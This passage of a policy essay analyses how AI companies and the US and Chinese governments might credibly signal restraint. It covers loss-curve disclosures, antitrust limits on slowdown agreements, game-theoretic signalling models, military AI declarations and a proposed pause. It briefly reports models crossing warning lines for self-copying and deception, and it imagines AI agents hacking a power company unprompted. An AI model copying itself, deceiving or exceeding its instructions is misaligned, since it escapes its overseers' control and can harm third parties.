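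But Anthropic was also under public pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", and METR's Ajeya Cotra had said she hoped other companies would follow. Publishing the curve also put Anthropic in a stronger position to criticize OpenAI's proposed limit. Concern for its reputation could therefore also explain the reversal, and telling the two explanations apart would require access to Anthropic's internal discussions.

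There is no direct evidence that either company now trusts the other more. Outside evaluators are a promising way to build trust, because one of them, METR, has access to both companies. It could tell each whether the other's safeguards worked without revealing training secrets, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that makes arms control difficult. This would require both companies to let METR publish clear conclusions, and each to believe that METR held the other to the same standard.

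Before September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's promise in September therefore cannot explain why Google and Meta first gave METR access. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), these four companies, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. As with safety frameworks, the wider industry seems to act when a government sets a deadline.

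The exchange over loss figures has spread less. Mowshowitz called on Google and every other frontier developer to publish theirs, but the new data Lorica discussed on 6 December came only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why acting alone is legally safer

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI trusted each other, an agreement to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agreed to train or release fewer models, customers could argue that they had restricted supply, much as if they had agreed to raise prices. Section 1 does not apply to a company that delays its own model unilaterally, because it has made no agreement. Another part of the Act covers companies acting alone, but only if they monopolize a market or try to. A company is unlikely to gain a monopoly by delaying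 its own product, because rivals can take its customers.

A concern for safety may not be a defense in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

Public exchanges are risky because courts can also infer an agreement from what companies say and do, although similar behavior alone is not enough. On 18 September, six days after Altman matched Amodei's promise, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Under the reciprocity view, the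 public support that the plaintiffs treat as evidence of a conspiracy would count as progress.

An invitation to collude can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how the company would end a price war with its rival. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. Under Osgood's plan for reducing tension, the first side announces its step and invites the other to reciprocate, so an AI company's lawyers might advise against following it. Publishing a loss curve is probably safer than saying "we will train more slowly if you do", since a curve also informs customers and researchers and proposes no terms.

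Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also asked the American government then for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Constantin notes that companies have nobody to ask for such a waiver in Europe, where they have generally had to judge for themselves since 2004 whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption.

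Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption broad enough to cover limits on training could also shield an agreement meant to protect profits. Guidance, for instance on which safety information companies may exchange, would carry less of this risk. But it might not protect companies from private lawsuits, and subscribers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

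The legal risk makes disclosure more useful as a substitute for agreement. In the first assurance game, a company that is 60% confident of its rival's restraint can expect 2.4 points from holding back. A reliable agreement would guarantee it 4 points, so an agreement is worth making only if the expected loss from legal risk is below 1.6 points. If disclosures raised the company's confidence to 80%, it could expect 3.2 points without an agreement, and that limit would fall to 0.8.

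A law that limited the pace of AI development would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with its competitors. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law. Amodei asks for one in his November essay, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

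## Signals between states about AI

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from agreeing to slow AI down, but fear of each other might. As Katzke and Futerman warned, a country might go to war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reduce that risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper defines powerful AI as systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks.

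A decisive advantage here means that a country could get its way in every area of power and stay in that position indefinitely. It is far from clear that AI could give a country this advantage, because the country would have to be almost safe from retaliation. Even so, a frightened rival might act before it knows whether AI can do this.

### Why an aggressive state would pay more for trust

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of threats to promises of restraint. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B, and they move in this order:

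1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B does not. A then decides whether to send a costly signal of restraint.
2. B sees whether A has sent the signal and decides whether to start a war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

Suppose states A and B would each lose 10 points in a war. If A gains its advantage and leaves B alone, both get 0. If A uses the advantage, B loses 100 points, an aggressive A gains 50 and a restrained A gains nothing. B will attack unless it sees a convincing signal that A is restrained.

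| | Restrained A | Aggressive A |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends no signal, and B attacks** | −10 | −10 |
| **Pays for a signal, and B trusts it** | 0, minus the cost | 50, minus the cost |
| **Most it would pay for the signal** | 10 | 60 |

A restrained state would give up as many as 10 points to avoid a war. An aggressive state would give up as many as 60, because B's trust also gives it the chance to dominate B later. It will therefore match any sunk cost a restrained state would accept, so B can't tell which type it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason. In Spence's job-market model, by contrast, less productive workers gain no more from education than others do, and it costs them more.

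Sunk costs could distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one if war were much worse for the restrained state. If a restrained A would lose 70 points in a war and an aggressive A would lose 10, only the restrained A would send a signal costing 65 points. But there is little reason to expect such a large difference.

Tied hands work differently because A incurs the penalty only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive A still gains 10 by using its advantage if the penalty is 40, but gains nothing if the penalty is 50 or more. Both types then promise restraint, and B can rely on the promise without being able to tell them apart, because neither type has a reason to break it.

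A penalty can reveal A's type only if an aggressive A would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, for instance because it expects B to catch up. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 15 points by leaving its advantage unused and 10 by going to war. If the penalty is above 60, its best option is to promise nothing and accept war. B then learns that A is aggressive, but this does not prevent the war.

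It is hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a rival and made the country dominant. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country might no longer need to deal with them. Patell and Guest think the country's reputation would still suffer somewhat, though probably not enough for that alone to make a promise credible.

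### Changes in power and changes of mind

Two difficulties weaken every kind of signal. Patell and Guest call the first the *power shift problem*. B has to judge from a signal how A would behave after AI has made A far more powerful, when penalties that seem large today may seem trivial. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3% of annual US output, but it would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

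The *type shift problem* is that A's intentions may change after it has sent an honest signal. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. In the example, B would lose 10 points in a war and 100 if A used its advantage, so B attacks if it thinks the chance of that is above 10%. Suppose a restrained A has a 4% chance each year of becoming aggressive, and no penalty would stop it then. B can tolerate a two-year wait, which carries a total chance of about 8%, but not a three-year wait, which carries about 12%. Regular diplomacy may help, because A can keep renewing its assurances and B can watch for a change.

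### Ways to bind a future government

A government could require its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty by adding a rule to their specifications. This would be a modest signal even if officials could easily get around the rule. The signal would be stronger if officials had to follow a public process to change the specifications, and if auditors monitored any copy of a model without the rule.

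More ambitiously, the government could try to build models that always refused to help overpower another country. Patell and Guest call measures that remove an option *foreclosure guarantees*. Such a guarantee would reassure B completely if B believed it. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret models. Even a model that followed the rule might help invent ordinary technology that A could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the rule. And if developers could make rules permanent across generations of AI, they could make a bad rule permanent too.

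With *escrow*, a reducible cost, A hands something valuable to a third party and loses it if A breaks its promise. If A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break the promise, so Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that A can use without ever getting it back. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. In the example, the chips would have to be worth at least 50 points to A. If A were powerful enough, it might take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked B.

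Some weapons might enforce promises about their own use. An *active shield* could fire only after an enemy had attacked, and a missile could disable itself on entering another country's airspace. However, each side would have an incentive to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A rule about where a missile is is easier to agree on than a rule about who attacked first.

Congress could also make it harder for a president to strike alone. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might last minutes and involve no soldiers, so that definition would have to change. But a rival might infer from rules written specifically for AI weapons that such weapons are coming.

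### Why partial reassurance can be enough

So far B has been certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments can't be certain that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that it would use one against them. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes restraint much easier to demonstrate.

Suppose B puts the three probabilities at 40%, 50% and 60%, each conditional on the ones before it. B then sees a 12% chance that A will overpower it, just above the 10% at which it would attack. If measures like those above lowered the last probability from 60% to 45%, the overall chance would fall to 9%, and B would wait. If B were certain of the first two, A would have to lower the last below 10% to prevent an attack.

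B would tolerate more risk if a war threatened to become nuclear. If B would lose 50 points in a war instead of 10, it would attack only when it thought the danger exceeded 50%. The reassurance also only has to last until B catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

But information about capabilities can undo the reassurance. If new training figures led B to put the chance that the United States was on course at 80% instead of 50%, the overall chance would rise from 9% to about 14%. A country that publishes evidence of both restraint and rapid progress may frighten its rival more than if it had published neither.

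### Declarations on military AI

The oldest American statement of restraint in this area is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are fielded, although the department can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The United States gave up little by issuing the directive, since it bans no weapon and the department can rewrite it.

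China has not published a directive comparable to the American one. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want those. Patell and Guest warn that rivals could take an update to the American directive as a sign that the United States knows of new AI capabilities, and speed up their own work.

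In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise, for instance, to test their systems, train the people who use them, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and has no inspections. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including most American allies, but not China, Russia or India. As with the pledge on anti-satellite tests, the countries whose restraint would have mattered most to the United States stayed out.

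The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the revised text of November 2023. It had already promised such control with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed that people should control such decisions. This is the clearest case of China answering an American declaration about AI. Neither government is known to have wanted a computer to make the decision, so both could agree without giving up anything they valued.

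The United States has since become less interested in declarations of this kind. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. A rival that took the 2023 declaration as evidence of lasting American intentions would have had to reconsider after one change of president.

President Trump nevertheless reached a broader understanding with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement could require real restraint if AI became much faster than human commanders, but neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in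 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement's effect depends largely on which operations count as major and whether a person with seconds to approve an attack is meaningfully involved.

### The incident channel

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI under Biden and held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi restarted the talks in May 2026. In September they agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which headline writers compared to the nuclear hotline. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

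China clearly responded in this case, but neither side had to go first or give up much. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the talks to also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, which might eventually require each side to reveal more.

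A government would give up more by using the channel than by setting it up. If it reported an incident, it would admit that it or one of its companies had lost control of a model, and it would reveal something about the model's capabilities. It might prefer to stay silent and hope nobody noticed. Agreed rules on what to report would make silence easier to criticize, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements don't even cover who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

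Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers without being told to. A prompt warning from the US government could stop China from treating this as a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so China would have little reason to believe the warning alone. Sharing records of what the agents had done, or helping to shut them down, would be more convincing.

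### What Chinese companies have promised

The three Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments were among the signatories without safety frameworks. But in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made safety commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research on the most advanced systems. These commitments resemble the Western ones in many ways, but they don't ask companies to name in advance the capabilities that would make them stop.

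In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line. It also reported that some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for copying themselves or for deception, and that most models had crossed the one for persuasion.

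These documents are easy to publish, although testing takes some work. Their contents suggest that Chinese researchers had read Western frameworks, but a Chinese company also has strong reasons to please its own government. That government already regulates public chatbots and published a national framework on AI risks in 2024. As with the Western frameworks, imitation and official pressure would produce much the same documents. There is no clear sign that any American company or agency became more restrained because of them.

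Chinese companies have been more open in another way, by letting anyone download many of their best models. American researchers can then test the models themselves without trusting the developer. DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after people could first run the model. Outsiders can learn a lot from this kind of openness about what a model can do, but less about the developer's restraint, because a company that releases the weights can no longer stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

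### When a rival cannot tell the company from the state

A foreign army may link a lab's AI research to state power even if the company that owns the lab sees the research as a commercial product. DeepMind is based in London and belongs to Google, a private American company. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, according to a 2025 dissertation that Patell and Guest quote.

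The researchers' reading had some basis. A government can buy what its companies make, and in 2025 the U.S. Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government might also take closer control of its AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. A rival that wrongly believes this has already happened will act on that belief.

Company disclosures may alarm a rival government that thinks this way more than they reassure it, even when they are sincere and other companies believe them. When OpenAI or Anthropic publishes figures that show rapid progress, the rival can assume that the American government will have access to the results. But if Anthropic delays a training run, the rival learns little about the American government, which has promised nothing and could turn to another company. The rival may even suspect that secret work continues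 elsewhere, as the general in charge of the Soviet biological weapons program probably told his superiors after Nixon's announcement.

Outside evaluators can't fix this on their own. METR can report on how Anthropic trains its models, but not on what the Defense Department does with them. A government could help by publicly limiting its own use of the models or by legally requiring all of a company's competitors to match its delay.

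Americans read Chinese companies in much the same way. In December 2024 DeepSeek disclosed that the final training run of its V3 model had cost only about $5.6 million in computing time. The following month, after DeepSeek released R1, American commentators treated its success as a sign that China was catching up, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Amodei responded with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that limits on selling advanced chips to China had become even more important. DeepSeek's openness was followed by calls for more competition between the two countries.

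### Whether to pause to show China that America is serious

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes the AI Futures Project's case for a much larger American signal. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

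Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In passages that Lifland quotes from the November essay, he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the September essay, he wanted to slow down while keeping the American lead, and to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

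Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that the American lead over China is far shorter. The United States could slow down alone and stay ahead if, for example, safety took one year and its lead were two. If safety took ten years instead, it would have to persuade China to slow down too, or accept either a dangerous system of its own or a Chinese lead.

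Unlike the sunk costs in Patell and Guest's model, a pause would reduce the lead that China fears. In the earlier example, halving the chance that the United States was on course for a decisive advantage would lower the overall danger from 12% to 6%, even if China's view of American intentions stayed the same. A long pause would also be unattractive to an aggressive government, because it would risk the dominance that government wanted. A short pause, like Anthropic's six-week training delay, would prove little.

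China might still misread a pause. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators took even the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. If China saw a pause as weakness, it could speed up to take advantage. Chinese officials would also want proof that no secret training was going on, and there is not yet a reliable way to provide it.

Export controls are central to the case for keeping the lead. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with the most powerful models, at least for a time. They could perhaps make that lead last, because AI can help build better AI. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But Patell and Guest expect rivals to fear an advantage that grows until nobody can catch up, so the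 same controls could also make a promise of restraint harder to believe.

The United States signaled both competition and cooperation to China in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Three days later, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw no conflict between that understanding and competition, and that he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expected the new controls to test the improvement in relations.

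Export controls could also become part of a bargain. After the May summit, Fudan University researchers observed that trade negotiators were now mainly in charge of the AI talks, and expected them to deal with both export controls and model governance. If the United States offered to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify, China would gain something by accepting. If the United States intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they may slow China down but give it no reason to hold back.
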